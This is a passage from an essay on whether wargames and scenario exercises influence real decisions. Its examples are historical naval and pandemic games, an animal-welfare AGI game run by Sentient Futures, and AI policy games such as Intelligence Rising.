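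Crimson Contagion also suggests that some lessons carry over to a different situation better than others. The shortages and the confusion over leadership would have mattered in almost any pandemic. But the lesson the White House could point to having acted on was the need for better influenza vaccines, which were little help against a coronavirus. In July 2004 the Federal Emergency Management Agency played a game that closely matched Hurricane Katrina, which struck the following year. Perla and McGrady observe that the game did not seem to help the agency respond effectively.

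### Two decades of games at the Naval War College

Perla and McGrady's prime example of success is the US Naval War College's games of the 1920s and 1930s, which they credit with helping to train the commanders who won the Pacific war. Most of the larger games had Japan as the enemy. Admiral Nimitz, who had studied at the college, said long afterwards that nothing in the war had surprised him except the kamikaze attacks.

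That is a generous recollection from a grateful former student. The games neglected Japanese night fighting, which hurt the Allies in August 1942, when they lost four heavy cruisers in a night battle off Savo Island. Historians also point out that officers spent much of their time refighting Jutland, the 1916 battle between British and German battleships, and much less on using submarines against merchant shipping, which later did enormous damage to Japan. The officers had also practised at sea in large annual exercises, and planners in Washington were working on the same war, so it is hard to say how much of the navy's readiness came from the games.

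The games' effect on carrier aviation is easier to trace. Joseph Reeves studied and then taught at the college in the early 1920s, when its games suggested that the number of aircraft a carrier could launch together mattered a great deal. In 1925 he took command of the battle fleet's aircraft. The navy's only carrier, the Langley, then operated with about 14 planes. Reeves made its crew launch and land planes faster and pack them more tightly, and within a few years it carried more than 40. Norman Friedman argues in *Winning a Future War* (2017) that such games did much to shape American naval aviation.

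This is much stronger evidence than Nimitz's compliment because it identifies a person, a decision and a number that changed. But Reeves had advantages that the players of an AI exercise lack. He went straight from the game room to a job in which he could act, and he could test the idea at sea, where the Langley's crew would soon have discovered if the games were wrong about launching aircraft.

### Animal advocates try their usual tactics

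In September 2025, Sentient Futures, an organisation that wants advanced AI to go well for animals as well as people, brought 19 leaders of the animal movement to Warsaw for a game about AGI and animal welfare. The game was adapted from the AI Futures Project's exercise and had four rounds over three hours. Players took roles that matched what they already knew about, including governments, AI companies, meat producers, campaigners and donors.

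The game's scenario began in January 2029, when China introduced an AI-run system for raising caged chickens at home and in parts of Africa. Advocates launched a huge campaign against it in Africa, but this made little difference because the chicken was cheap and plentiful. Their undercover investigation in China failed. The US government banned cultivated meat, which is grown from animal cells, in the first round. It later revoked some campaign groups' charitable status after lobbying by the meat industry.

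The advocates' one success that looked like a model for others was a strike by vegan employees at a large AI company over the use of its technology in farming. The strike worked briefly, until American companies achieved AGI, the workers became replaceable, and the government ordered the company to fire them. By the last round, the United States and China were close to war, and governments cared much more about food prices and supply than about animal welfare.

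Players left saying their normal strategies had become completely ineffective. One said the movement should stop relying on what had worked in the past ten years. This looks like the opposite of own-side bias, since people who had built their careers on campaigning watched campaigns fail.

The result was less unwelcome to the host, however, because Sentient Futures exists to prepare the movement for AI, and it had set out to test whether the movement's strategies would hold up as AI advanced. If ordinary campaigning had worked well, the players would have been pleased, but the organisation would have found it harder to argue that the movement needs to prepare.

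The format also gave campaigning little chance to work, because social movements often need years to change opinion and those in the game had four rounds. The players admitted that they had no proper strategy for the animal groups. An earlier run of the animal game also ended in a confrontation between the United States and China, but it does little to confirm this result because both runs used a format built around an AI race. Sentient Futures says that next time it would make players devote more of their actions to animals. It presents the outcome as a starting point for discussion, not as a prediction.

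The players' behaviour may be more informative than the ending. Welfare groups and meat companies began to agree on measures of animal welfare that the new farms could monitor. The work stalled because no law or retailer required it, and the advocates put their energy back into opposition campaigns, though the script didn't force them to. An organisation could act on this now without first deciding whether a war over AI is likely.

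Sentient Futures concluded that advocates should build relationships with AI companies, partly because newly rich employees gave the movement hundreds of millions of dollars in the game. But that amount came from people imagining how generous AI workers would be, and the room was full of people who would like to receive the money.

### Whether an AI exercise has changed a policy

There seems to be no public record of a government adopting, dropping or rewriting an AI policy because of a game. Such a change may have happened in private, since officials seldom explain where an idea came from. Organisers can usually document only attendance. Technology Strategy Roleplay's trustees estimated that about 150 people from 11 clients played Intelligence Rising in the period up to April 2024, and they list government AI teams among the kinds of clients they have had. RAND's Day After AGI series has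 reached many current officials. This shows that games reach decision-makers, but not that those people decided anything differently as a result.

Other organisations have also taken up the format. In a piece reposted by The Living Library, Google DeepMind staff wrote that they were building on the example of Intelligence Rising, which more than 250 people had played by then. This suggests that the game influenced other games, but it doesn't show that it influenced real decisions. In a few years, it would also be useful to know which assumptions, if any, British officials dropped after using the UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026).

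The clearest documented change is the AI Futures Project's decision to give more priority to verification. Its earlier and later positions are clear, and the people who changed their minds explained why. But the change came from writing a scenario, and it affected a think tank's recommendation, which is much easier to change than government policy.

A game can also affect policy indirectly, by reaching the public. Technology Strategy Roleplay pledged up to £200,000 towards a documentary film based on its approach and ran special games to support it. The trustees expected their work designing and adjudicating those games to make the stories in the resulting publication more realistic. It may have, but viewers will see only the finished story and, unlike players, can't dispute a ruling in the debrief.

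Advocates of wargaming sometimes blame games' lack of influence on poor contacts. Inkstick's *It's Time to Rethink Our Wargames* argues that insights reach policy only when people carry them there, and that too many games are echo chambers or lack connections to anyone in power. Reeves's career supports the point about people. But better contacts spread bad lessons as easily as good ones, which is a concern with a game as well connected as Dark Winter.

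Even in a well-documented case, it can be unclear whether a game influenced a decision. In March 1998 the White House ran a game about biological terrorism. President Clinton called a special cabinet meeting on the subject on 10 April and then asked Congress for another $294 million for counterterrorism. But at about the same time he had read *The Cobra Event*, Richard Preston's novel about a biological attack, which alarmed him so much that he asked intelligence experts whether it was credible. According to the journalists Tom Mangold and Jeff Goldberg, whom Perla and McGrady cite, the novel affected him more than everything he had learned from official sources. The game may have added to the novel's effect, or Clinton might have asked for the same money without the game.
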